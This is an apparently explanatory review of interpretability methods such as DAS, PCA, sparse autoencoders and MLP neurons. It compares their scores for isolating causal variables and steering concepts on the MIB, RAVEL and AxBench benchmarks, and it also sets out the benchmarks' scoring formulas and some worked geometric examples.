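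In Llama-3.1, DAS seemed to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers when the sources changed only the carry. Mueller and colleagues think it had probably found the tens digit of the answer instead, since the two are perfectly correlated in these pairs. DAS failed completely on random sources, where the correlation is not perfect. Most of its best-layer score of 65 must therefore come from the pairs in which the carry and the tens digit change together.

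Mueller and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two models comes from how they split numbers into tokens. Llama-3.1 represents "17" as one token, whereas Gemma-2 splits it into "1" and "7". They also offer two explanations for the poor results overall. The models may not compute a carry at all, or they may encode it in a way that no set of directions can isolate. MIB can't show which explanation is right, because a low score only rules out the features already tested.

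### Who receives the apple

The last task, indirect object identification (IOI), uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". An attention layer is made up of parallel units called heads, and earlier work on GPT-2 small had found four that make the model less likely to repeat "John". These heads carry one signal for which name is the subject and another for whether that name comes first or second in the opening clause.

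Here the algorithm predicts a number instead of a word. The number is the logit difference, meaning the score that the model gives to the right name minus the score that it gives to the subject. Mueller and colleagues fitted this formula to their own swaps:

logit difference = 0.048 + 0.768 · T + 2.005 · P

T is 1 if the name signal is unchanged and −1 if the swap inverts it, and P is defined the same way for the position signal. The formula predicts 2.82 with no swap, 1.29 after inverting the name signal, −1.19 after inverting the position signal, and −2.73 after inverting both.

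Each method has to find a separate feature for each signal in the outputs of the four heads. Mueller and colleagues measure the mean squared error between the predicted and actual logit differences, so lower scores are better. The heads are fixed in advance, so the scores are not averaged over layers.

| Method | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Masked neurons | 2.22 | 2.35 |
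| Masked PCA | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

DAS has the lowest error for both signals, but for the position its error is almost the same as that of masked neurons. Assigning whole heads to the signals also partly separates them. Mueller and colleagues tried every combination of the four heads, then assigned three to the position and the remaining one to the name.

The fit is loose in absolute terms. An error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.44, while inverting the name should change the logit difference by only 1.54. Some of this error may come from the formula rather than the features, because the formula makes the same four predictions for every sentence. Either way, DAS's lead on this task is narrower evidence than its lead on the order variable, especially since it comes from one small model.

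### Principal components against SAE features

In the results of Mueller and colleagues, masked SAE features have a higher average than masked principal components in 10 of the 16 comparisons that include both methods, a lower one in 5 and the same one in 1. The SAE features lead on all six RAVEL comparisons, but by only 1 to 3 points, while the principal components lead on ARC by 8 to 17 points. These results are more mixed than the paper's summary, where Mueller and colleagues write that masked SAE features do worse than every method except the whole-vector swap, with MCQA as the exception.

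When each method is scored at its best layer, PCA beats SAE features in 9 of the 16 comparisons, loses in 4 and ties in 3. On the answer variable of MCQA in Gemma-2, PCA averages 57 across layers and the SAE averages 73, but at their best layers PCA reaches 96 and the SAE 90. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on both the task and the measure.

PCA's low averages on MCQA are probably due to a lack of data. Mueller and colleagues had only about 100 training examples and suspect that this harmed the components. Their suspicion is plausible because PCA on N vectors can find at most N − 1 directions with any variance, so a few hundred vectors leave most of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1 8B undetermined. The SAEs don't have this problem because their developers trained them on large amounts of general text. On ARC, which has 2,251 training questions, PCA scores higher than the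 SAE.

On the order variable, masked SAE features score lower at their best layer than a swap of the whole vector, in both multiple-choice tasks and both models that have SAE results. On MCQA in Gemma-2, the masked features score 65 and the whole-vector swap scores 77. Some information about the position may lie in the SAE's reconstruction error, which MIB keeps at its base value whichever features the mask selects. The mask may also have failed to select the right features from so many.

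Masked neurons have a higher average than masked SAE features in all 16 comparisons, and a higher average than masked principal components in 16 of 18, so there is little reason to replace neurons with either.

### Non-linear layers during training

Researchers can submit methods to MIB's public leaderboards. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal variable track. They submitted two variants of DAS that add non-linear functions while the features are still being trained.

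The larger variant passes the features x through a small network:

hidden values = GeLU(W_u x)

new features = tanh(W_d · hidden values)

W_u and W_d are learned matrices. GeLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. The team's simpler variant, called orthogonal, applies only tanh. Arad and colleagues give results for Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5.

| Variable and model | DAS | Orthogonal variant | Larger variant |
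|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | Not reported |
| MCQA answer, Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | Not reported | 95 (100) |
| MCQA order, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | Not reported | 81 (94) |
| MCQA answer, Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
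| MCQA order, Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

The gains are large on RAVEL, averaging 8 to 12 points, and small on multiple choice. Arad and colleagues describe them as significant across tasks and models, but the orthogonal variant did not improve on DAS on the addition task. If the carry's poor results came from a non-linear encoding, this variant was not enough to capture it. The team submitted nothing for Gemma-2, ARC or IOI.

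The extra network does not explain the improvement on RAVEL, because the orthogonal variant does just as well without it. Arad and colleagues also say that the larger variant uses its network only during training. If the finished feature is then an ordinary set of directions, better directions already existed and standard DAS failed to find them. Mueller and colleagues say that they did not search exhaustively for the best DAS settings, so better tuning might account for some of the gain. Arad and colleagues also caution that a flexible featurizer may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

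### Regions instead of directions

DAS, PCA and SAEs all use directions that have the same meaning everywhere in the space of activity. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the space into regions, each with its own centre and its own directions. Their method is a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). Factor analysis is a relative of PCA that explains a vector by a few underlying factors plus separate noise in each neuron. MFA fits many such models together, one per region:

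h = μ_k + W_k z + noise

Here μ_k is the centre of region k, the columns of W_k are the main directions of variation within it, and z gives the position of h along those directions. In Llama-3.1, for example, one region covered uses of the word "National". One of its directions promoted words about sports leagues, and another promoted words about committees and congresses.

Training needs no concept labels and adjusts the centres, directions and noise to make the observed vectors as probable as possible. To test the method on MIB, Shafran and colleagues assign each vector to its most probable region and train a mask that selects what to copy from the source. The mask can select the region's identity, which determines the centre, and individual coordinates within that region.

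They report the following best-layer scores. The multiple-choice rows refer to the order variable of MCQA.

| Variable and model | MFA | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked PCA | Masked SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 71.7 |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 58.9 |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 65.0 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 64.9 |
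| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 78.1 | 74.0 | 70.6 |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 57.6 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 70.5 | 91.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 65.6 |

MFA beats masked SAE features in every row and masked neurons in five of the six RAVEL rows. It also beats PCA everywhere except on multiple choice in Llama-3.1. MFA learns its coordinates without labels, so these results show that poor scores for PCA and SAEs on MIB don't rule out better unsupervised methods.

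MFA does less well against DAS, leading only on the continent, by 1.5 points in Gemma-2 and 0.5 in Llama-3.1. Shafran and colleagues say they took the DAS scores from MIB, but Mueller and colleagues list slightly higher values for the continent, 85 in Gemma-2 and 83 in Llama-3.1. With those values, MFA's lead in Gemma-2 nearly disappears and DAS leads in Llama-3.1. MFA looks better when the continent scores are averaged over layers, with about 78 in Gemma-2 compared with 75 for DAS. On multiple choice, however, DAS is ahead by 12 points in Gemma-2 and 21 in Llama-3.1.

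MFA also had some advantages in the test. Shafran and colleagues trained it on MIB's own training prompts, whereas the public SAEs were trained on general text. They also tried several numbers of regions and directions and reported the best combination on the validation split, which tends to inflate the scores a little. In Llama-3.1, the orthogonal variant from the shared task is a stronger competitor than DAS, and had already reached 89, 79 and 79 on continent, country and language.

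When Shafran and colleagues restricted the mask to the centres in Gemma-2, the RAVEL scores stayed almost the same, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39. They also replaced the mixture with a single factor analysis over the whole space. This matched MFA on RAVEL, so dividing the space into regions brought no benefit there. On multiple choice, it scored only 35.0 in Gemma-2 and 34.8 in Llama-3.1, close to the 33 that a swap with no effect would score. The order of the options is therefore the only variable in these tests for which local directions clearly helped, and also the one where MFA trails DAS by the most.

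## Do sparse autoencoders separate concepts better than neurons?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because most neurons respond to several concepts, and they hoped each SAE feature would represent only one. But in tests that swap features to change one fact about a city without changing a related fact, SAEs have rarely done better than neurons. Newer SAEs can partly separate such facts, but still much less well than a supervised rotation.

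### The case for sparse features

An SAE seems well suited to recovering concepts if a model represents more of them in a vector than the vector has dimensions, and only a few are active at any one token. This is because the SAE also has more entries than the vector has dimensions and activates only a few at a time.

In the two-neuron model, where attribute A lies along u and attribute B along v, the ideal SAE dictionary consists of the directions u, −u, v and −v. Each value of an attribute needs its own feature because a feature's activity can't be negative. Swapping the two features for A would flip A and leave B unchanged, as DAS does using the direction u. An SAE that learned this dictionary would have found these directions without any labels.

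Some tests support the idea that SAE features separate concepts better than neurons. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for comparing SAEs. In one, GPT-4o mini describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Its predictions were much better for SAE features than for MLP neurons, principal components or neurons of the residual stream. Single SAE features also predicted labelled concepts, such as the profession in a biography, better than single neurons of the residual stream, whose accuracy was about 65 per cent. But neither test measures whether changing a feature changes the model's output.

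### Four SAEs for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger ran an early intervention test in 2024 on four public SAEs for GPT-2 small. They tried to change the country the model gives for a city without changing the continent, and the reverse. Several of their choices made the task easier for the SAEs. They used only cities with single-token names, put five solved examples in every prompt, and drew the test pairs from the same 40 cities as the training pairs.

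They trained a mask to select features from each SAE and, as a baseline, another to select neurons. As a skyline, they trained a DAS rotation together with a mask. The table gives the Disentangle scores.

| Coordinates | Layer 1, country changed | Layer 1, continent changed | Layer 5, country changed | Layer 5, continent changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
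| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Two Apollo SAEs | 54 and 59 | 52 and 57 | 44 and 44 | 39 and 40 |

Only the OpenAI SAE matched the neurons, and none of the SAEs came close to DAS.

The neuron baseline is also weaker than its score of about 72 suggests. To change the country at layer 1, the mask swapped 89 per cent of the neurons. The model then gave the new country in 96 per cent of cases but kept the old continent in only 46 per cent. To change the continent, the mask swapped 12 per cent of the neurons, which preserved the country in 97 per cent of cases but produced the right continent in only 48 per cent. If slightly under half of the city pairs share a continent, swapping every neuron in the first case and none in the second would give similar results, because the continent in those pairs is correct whatever is swapped.

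A method may therefore score near 73 without separating the concepts. The OpenAI SAE kept the continent in 51 per cent of cases when it changed the country at layer 1, so both it and the neurons it tied with probably failed mostly to separate the two. DAS changed the country in 94 per cent of cases and kept the continent in 93 per cent.

Chaudhary and Geiger's test of reconstruction without a swap allows a rough estimate of how much of the SAEs' shortfall comes from reconstruction error, though they don't calculate this themselves. At layer 1, the OpenAI SAE lost only about 5 per cent of the correct answers but scored 21 to 23 points below DAS, so reconstruction error could explain at most roughly a quarter of that gap. The Bloom SAE lost about half of the correct answers and scored 51 points below DAS, so reconstruction error could explain most of its gap.

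At layer 5, the Apollo SAEs preserved more of the country answers than the Bloom SAE (83 and 84 per cent, against 77), but scored 20 points lower when the country was the target. Their features must have been worse for this purpose, or harder for the mask to choose among. These estimates are rough, and a result at layer 1 doesn't fit them. An Apollo SAE whose plain reconstruction preserved only about 1 per cent of the correct answers there still gave the right country after 86 per cent of the swaps.

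### RAVEL as a test for newer SAEs

GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and knows few facts about cities, so better SAEs on a better model might separate concepts better. *SAEBench* covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. Its version of RAVEL uses three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender).

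Huang and colleagues had used a classifier to select SAE features. Karvonen and colleagues instead used MDBM, the multi-task mask. They trained it on 7,000 examples, half requiring the answer to change and half requiring it to stay the same, and tested it on another 3,000. They also trained a rotation and a mask together on the same two objectives as a supervised skyline, and this skyline had a Disentangle score of 87.

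The SAEs differed in width, which is the number of features in the dictionary, and in L0, the average number of features active on a token. The main results for RAVEL were:

- Scores generally rose with L0 and were best above 400, whereas researchers usually choose values between 20 and 200.
- At a width of about 65,000 and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored highest.
- The original ReLU design scored lowest.

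*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2025) describes the winning design, which nests several dictionaries inside one another and trains them together. The smaller dictionaries have to reconstruct the vector using only their own features, which pushes them to learn general concepts and leaves the specific ones to the larger dictionaries.

Karvonen and colleagues report that most SAEs became worse at isolating concepts as they got wider, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Part of their evidence comes from a test called spurious correlation removal, which Chanin later found unreliable. On synthetic data, it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. RAVEL did better, with Disentangle scores that had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across five runs on one SAE. However, Chanin couldn't check RAVEL against known features because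 it needs a real language model.

Those runs gave the average of 70.6 on Gemma-2-2B mentioned earlier. Doing nothing would score about 50 on this test, so the SAE covers a little over half the distance from 50 to the skyline of 87. This comparison is approximate because *SAEBench* lists only one skyline for all its SAEs.

More recent designs have produced similar scores. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), one SAE configuration for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B averages 71.7 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. A one-point gain from a new design may therefore be due to chance.

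These scores are clearly better than doing nothing, but they don't show that SAE features beat neurons, because *SAEBench* gives no RAVEL score for masked neurons. It compares SAEs with principal components and the supervised skyline instead. MIB tested neurons and SAE features with the same kind of mask, and the masked neurons had the higher average in every comparison.

### Why the features fall short

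Reconstruction error is probably not the main problem for newer SAEs. MIB corrects for it by adding the error back, and SAE features still scored below neurons there. When Karvonen and colleagues applied the same correction on RAVEL, it often lowered the Disentangle score by about 2 points, probably because the error still contains facts about the base city, which push the model back towards its old answer. Matryoshka SAEs also beat some designs on RAVEL that reconstruct vectors slightly more accurately. Neither version of the test shows how an SAE with no error would score, but accurate reconstruction is evidently not enough to separate concepts well.

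Another possible cause is feature splitting, where an SAE divides one concept among many features. A larger dictionary might have separate features for Asian capitals, Asian ports and Asian food instead of one for Asia. With enough training data, a learned mask can still select all of these features and swap them together.

A mask can't repair a feature that mixes two concepts, and the sparsity penalty can encourage such mixtures. The two-neuron model shows why. The ideal dictionary (u, −u, v and −v) needs two active features for every input, each with a value of 1. A dictionary whose directions run along the neuron axes reconstructs all four inputs just as well with one active feature:

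| Input | Hidden vector | Active with u and v | Active with the neuron axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = +1, B = +1 | (1.41, 0) | u and v | Neuron 1, positive |
| A = +1, B = −1 | (0, 1.41) | u and −v | Neuron 2, positive |
| A = −1, B = +1 | (0, −1.41) | −u and v | Neuron 2, negative |
| A = −1, B = −1 | (−1.41, 0) | −u and −v | Neuron 1, negative |

The total activity is 2 for the first dictionary and 1.41 for the second, so the L1 penalty favours the second. Each feature in the second dictionary stands for a combination of A and B, so no subset of its features can be used to flip A alone. The penalty works against separation here because A and B are both present in every input. Every city likewise has both a country and a language, though a real SAE has to represent far more than two attributes and may not have enough features for every combination.

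Feature absorption is a related problem for concepts where one implies the other. Every city in India is in Asia, so an SAE can activate fewer features if its "India" feature also includes the direction for Asia and its "Asia" feature activates only for cities elsewhere in Asia. Swapping the "India" feature then changes the continent along with the country.

The evidence on mixing is suggestive but inconsistent. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active feature, which would explain why RAVEL scores rise with L0. The good results of Matryoshka SAEs are also consistent with this explanation, since their design reduces absorption. However, *C²R* (2026) presents a training penalty that reduces both splitting and absorption in a standard SAE but leaves its RAVEL score about the same. Matryoshka SAEs reduce both problems further, so the improvement from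 C²R may have been too small to change the score, or Matryoshka's advantage may have another source.

A third explanation is that the training text rarely mentions the concept, so the SAE doesn't learn a feature for it. Chanin builds this idea into his synthetic data, which has 16,384 true features with steadily falling frequencies. He assumes that an SAE with 4,096 features learns roughly the most frequent 4,096, but this is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding about language models. Rarity also doesn't explain the original RAVEL result well, because Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on sentences that all mentioned entities of the relevant type, and the SAEs still scored no better than doing nothing. Rarity may matter more for small countries than for continents. Comparing scores for common and rare values of the same attribute would be a simple test.

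Poor feature selection probably hurt the SAEs in the original RAVEL, which used a classifier to choose features. It can't be the whole explanation, because SAEs also failed to beat neurons in the two studies that selected features with a mask trained on swaps. The mask may still select poorly from 65,000 features. Karvonen and colleagues trained it for two passes through the data and the skyline for ten, so longer training might close some of the gap. Comparing a classifier and a mask on the same SAE would show how much the choice between them matters.

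A capable mask can also make a poor dictionary score well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose decoder directions were random and stayed fixed during training reached Disentangle scores of 57 to 62. The paper describes SAEs with frozen parts as equivalent to fully trained ones on RAVEL, which seems too strong because trained SAEs have scored about 71 elsewhere. Still, a score of 60 is clearly above 50, so some of a trained SAE's score may come from the mask's search rather than the directions the SAE learned.

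### MLP neurons as an alternative

All the neurons in these comparisons are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes have no special role in the transformer's design. MLP neurons are a more promising alternative to SAE features. An MLP layer computes a list of activations a₁, a₂, …, passing each through a non-linear function, and then combines them into its output:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

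Each MLP neuron has a single activation and adds a fixed direction, wᵢ, to the residual stream. This makes it much like an SAE feature, but a neuron is part of the model itself and has no reconstruction error.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons and sparse autoencoders for tracing circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a behaviour. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored each component by multiplying the change in its activation when the subject switches between singular and plural by the estimated effect of that activation on the model's preference. The highest-scoring components formed the circuit.

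They then set everything outside the circuit to its average value. If the circuit is good, the model should still prefer the right verb, and it should lose that preference when the circuit itself is set to average values instead. About 200 MLP neurons came close to perfect scores on both tests, matching SAE features.

Earlier studies found neurons much worse than SAE features, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices. First, those studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the activations have already been mixed together. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the studies estimated each component's effect with the usual method, which is noisy in deep models. SAE features kept a slight lead until Arora and colleagues also replaced that method with one that treats the non-linear steps as linear.

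This result removes one common reason for preferring SAEs, which is that circuits made of neurons are too large to study. It is consistent with the finding that neurons are polysemantic, because a circuit can be small even if each of its neurons also takes part in many other behaviours. The agreement task doesn't measure whether those other behaviours are preserved, and no one has shown that MLP neurons would separate a city's country from its continent.

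Some SAE features are close copies of MLP neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines two SAEs with 262,144 features each, trained on the output of the same MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points. About 4.4 per cent of the features closely followed the direction of a single neuron, and these accounted for 19 per cent of the active tokens. Of these features, 83 per cent reappeared in the second SAE, compared with 1.2 per cent of the others. It's hard to argue that the other features are the model's own units if they depend so heavily on the random starting point.

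An SAE may also miss units that exist in a model, even when the model has the sparse structure that SAEs assume. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known directions. Transcoders, which also use the layer's input, recovered those directions better than SAEs trained on the output alone, with an average cosine similarity to the true directions that was 53 per cent higher.

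### Finding concepts that nobody has named

Defenders of SAEs can reply that none of these tests measure how well a method suggests concepts nobody has thought to look for. DAS needs someone to name a concept and write prompts with expected answers, while an SAE offers thousands of candidates before anyone has a hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with labelled concepts examine only a fraction of each SAE's features, so an SAE with a poor feature for "country" could still contain a good one for a concept no researcher had thought to test.

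This is a fair objection to calling SAEs useless because of their RAVEL scores, but a weaker defence of the features themselves. SAE training doesn't use labels, so it can't treat "continent" differently from a concept without a name. If SAEs often fail to isolate the concepts we can check, we should expect similar failures among those we can't, unless the ones we can check are unusually hard. RAVEL's attributes may well be unusually hard, because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose ones that are related to each other.

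When SAEs are used for discovery, a feature can also look meaningful without reflecting anything the model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on an untrained copy of the model with random weights. GPT-4o mini could describe the random model's features almost as well as the trained model's. Readable features can therefore come from patterns in the text that pass through any network. The trained model's SAEs predicted labelled concepts much better, however, so their features reflected more than those patterns.

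MLP neurons are an alternative to SAEs for discovering concepts, because they don't need labels either and require no extra training. Arora and colleagues studied questions that require finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that map the city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by steering them.

A direct test of discovery would hide the names of the attributes from researchers. They would choose features by description alone, predict what each one does, and then swap it to see whether the output changes as predicted while related answers stay the same. Running the test on both SAE features and MLP neurons would show whether the SAE's easier descriptions lead to better predictions about the model.

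## Do the same methods win when the goal is to steer free text?

In RAVEL and MIB, a swap succeeds if the model gives one particular answer. Steering has the looser goal of making the model work a chosen concept into whatever it is writing. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on hundreds of concepts. A direction learned under supervision steered much better than SAE features or principal components, which fits the results on the other two benchmarks. But on average, none of the methods that edited the model's activations did as well as a prompt telling the model to mention the concept.

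AxBench doesn't test single neurons or DAS, so it can't confirm the rest of the ranking. The method it tests that is closest to a learned rotation is ReFT-r1, which learns one direction at one layer.

### Concepts taken from SAE labels

The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with short descriptions, mostly written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini. Wu and colleagues took 500 descriptions for each of four layers, layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. Typical concepts are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

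This choice helps SAEs in one way, because every concept comes with a feature that supposedly represents it. But the descriptions are based on the texts that activate each feature, so they may be wrong about how the feature affects the model's output.

Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples by working the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. The negative examples are Gemma's answers to other instructions and are reused for every concept. The data for one concept cost less than one US cent.

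About 72 more examples per concept are used to test detection. Some are hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept but in a different sense. For a banking concept, a hard negative might mention a river bank.

### Scoring detection and steering

In the detection test, each method rates how strongly the concept is present in each passage. The method's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random passage with the concept gets a higher rating than a random passage without it. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

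For steering, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a set of instructions for testing chat models. The steered model answered each one in up to 128 tokens, at 14 different steering strengths. GPT-4o mini then gave each text a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for each of the following:

- **Concept:** how well the text incorporates the concept.
- **Instruction:** how closely the text relates to the instruction.
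- **Fluency:** how natural the language is.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so marks of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0. A fluent text about the concept that ignores the instruction therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. For each concept and method, five of the instructions are used to choose the best steering strength and the other five to compute the score.

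An intervention that does nothing scores close to 0 here, because the concept rarely appears in the text without steering. On RAVEL, the same intervention would score almost 50 out of 100.

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, which a text gets for marks of 1, 1 and 1. The share of a method's texts that avoided a zero therefore can't exceed its average score. SAE steering averaged 0.165, so at least 83 per cent of its texts got a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency.

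### How the methods steer

Difference-in-means needs no gradient training. It averages the hidden vectors over all tokens in the positive examples and subtracts the average over the negative ones:

w = mean of h (positive) − mean of h (negative)

After scaling w to length 1, the method detects the concept with the product h·w and steers by adding the direction to the hidden vector at each token:

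h_new = h + αw

The strength α is the steering factor multiplied by the largest activation along w in the detection data.

In the two-neuron model, suppose attribute A is +1 in all the positive examples and −1 in all the negative ones. If B is balanced in both groups, the difference is 2u and the method finds the right direction. If B averages +0.5 in the positive examples and −0.5 in the negative ones, the difference is 2u + v. The direction then leans 27 degrees towards v, and steering towards A also raises B. Something similar could happen in AxBench, where GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so w may partly encode the difference between their styles.

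Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which detects the concept, and a decoder direction, which replaces w in the steering formula. Wu and colleagues used public GemmaScope SAEs and, for each description, the feature it belonged to. In a variant called SAE-A, they instead chose the feature with the highest AUROC on the training examples. They also tried clamping, which sets the feature to a fixed value instead of adding to the vector, but its average steering score was only 0.088.

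ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning) learns a single direction w for both detection and steering. One training step works as follows:

1. Compute the activation ReLU(h·w) at every token.
2. Take the average m of the k largest activations.
3. Add m·w to the hidden vector at every token.
4. Run the rest of the model and measure how probable it makes the positive response.

The loss is

loss = −log P(positive response, with m·w added) + λ · (sum of the activations outside the k largest)

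The first term trains the direction to make the model write about the concept. The second keeps the activation low on most tokens, which helps with detection. Once trained, ReFT-r1 steers the same way as difference-in-means.

Like DAS, ReFT-r1 learns from how an intervention changes the model's output. DAS replaces the component along its directions with the value from a source input, whereas ReFT-r1 adds to the component. DAS also usually uses many directions.

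AxBench includes another method, LoReFT, whose formula looks even more like DAS:

h_new = (I − WᵀW)h + Wᵀ(Ah + b)

The rows of W are orthogonal unit vectors, as in DAS, but the new values come from Ah + b, a learned function of the same hidden vector, rather than from a source input. Wu and colleagues treat LoReFT as a finetuning baseline. It acts at four layers, so it can change the model more than ReFT-r1 can. Their other finetuning baselines include LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to the model's weights.

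For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini writes a prompt for each concept that tells Gemma to include the concept in its answers, even where it seems out of place. The prompt, which may include examples, comes before the instruction.

### What AxBench found

The table gives averages over the four locations. The steering vector is a direction trained only to make the positive responses more probable.

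| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A (feature chosen with labels) | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10 of Gemma-2 2B, close to prompting's 0.698. In the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at layer 20 and 0.401 at layer 31, while prompting rose to about 1.07 at both layers. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, which helps prompting.

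Wu and colleagues compared the methods concept by concept, counting ties as half a win. ReFT-r1 had a win rate of 82 per cent against the SAE. Difference-in-means had a win rate of only 59 per cent, so its lead over the SAE is much less secure.

PCA had a harder task here than on RAVEL or MIB because Wu and colleagues used only the first principal component of the positive examples, whereas those benchmarks used labels or swaps to choose among many components. The direction in which texts about rental services vary most may be unrelated to rental services, so we can infer little from the low score about PCA with a learned mask.

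ReFT-r1 needs examples of each concept, while an SAE comes with thousands of features already trained. To reduce this disadvantage, Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on about 16,000 concepts, then trained a copy of Gemma-2 2B to predict a concept's direction from its description alone. For concepts it had not seen, the predicted directions scored 0.415 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 0.466 at layer 20 of the 9B model. These scores are below those of ReFT-r1 with examples (0.509 and 0.630) but well above those of the SAE (0.151 and 0.191).

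### Good detectors that steer badly

A direction's detection score is a poor predictor of how well it steers. The probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but scored lower than PCA on steering. Choosing SAE features by their AUROC raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

One reason is that the detection test doesn't require much knowledge of the model. A classifier that only counts the words in a passage, with no access to Gemma's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues say the classifier exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. Another method could score above 0.9 by picking up the same biases.

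Geometry provides another reason. Suppose that a model stores A along a = (1, 0) and B along b = (0.71, 0.71), so that the two directions are not at right angles:

h = A·a + B·b

To read A without interference from B, a detector needs a direction at right angles to b, such as p = (0.71, −0.71). But p equals 1.41·a − b, so adding p to the hidden vector raises A by 1.41 and also lowers B by 1. Adding a would raise only A, even though a is a worse detector, because h·a equals A + 0.71·B. The best direction for reading a concept is also the best for writing it only if the concept's direction is at right angles to the others that vary with it.

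Later work has found the same gap between detecting a concept and steering towards it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares two trained methods, a "shift adapter" and a LoRA, on AxBench's concepts in Gemma-2 2B. The shift adapter came within 6 per cent of the LoRA's steering score but was worse at telling texts with the concept from texts without it. For SAEs, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering towards it.

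Wu and colleagues' tuning may also have widened the gap. To save computation, they chose the training settings for all the learned directions by detection performance. This is an odd way to tune the steering vector, which they trained only to steer and which came last, at 0.026.

### What the instruction mark misses

Steering can pull a text away from its subject, and the instruction mark measures this. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) asked Gemma-2 9B for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, while amplifying a feature for China. The model recommended sights in Beijing. It got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so the overall score was 0. When they amplified a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. This response got 2, 1 and 2 on the same three marks,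 for an overall score of 1.5.

Wu and colleagues found that raising the steering factor lowered the instruction score for every method. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any given instruction score.

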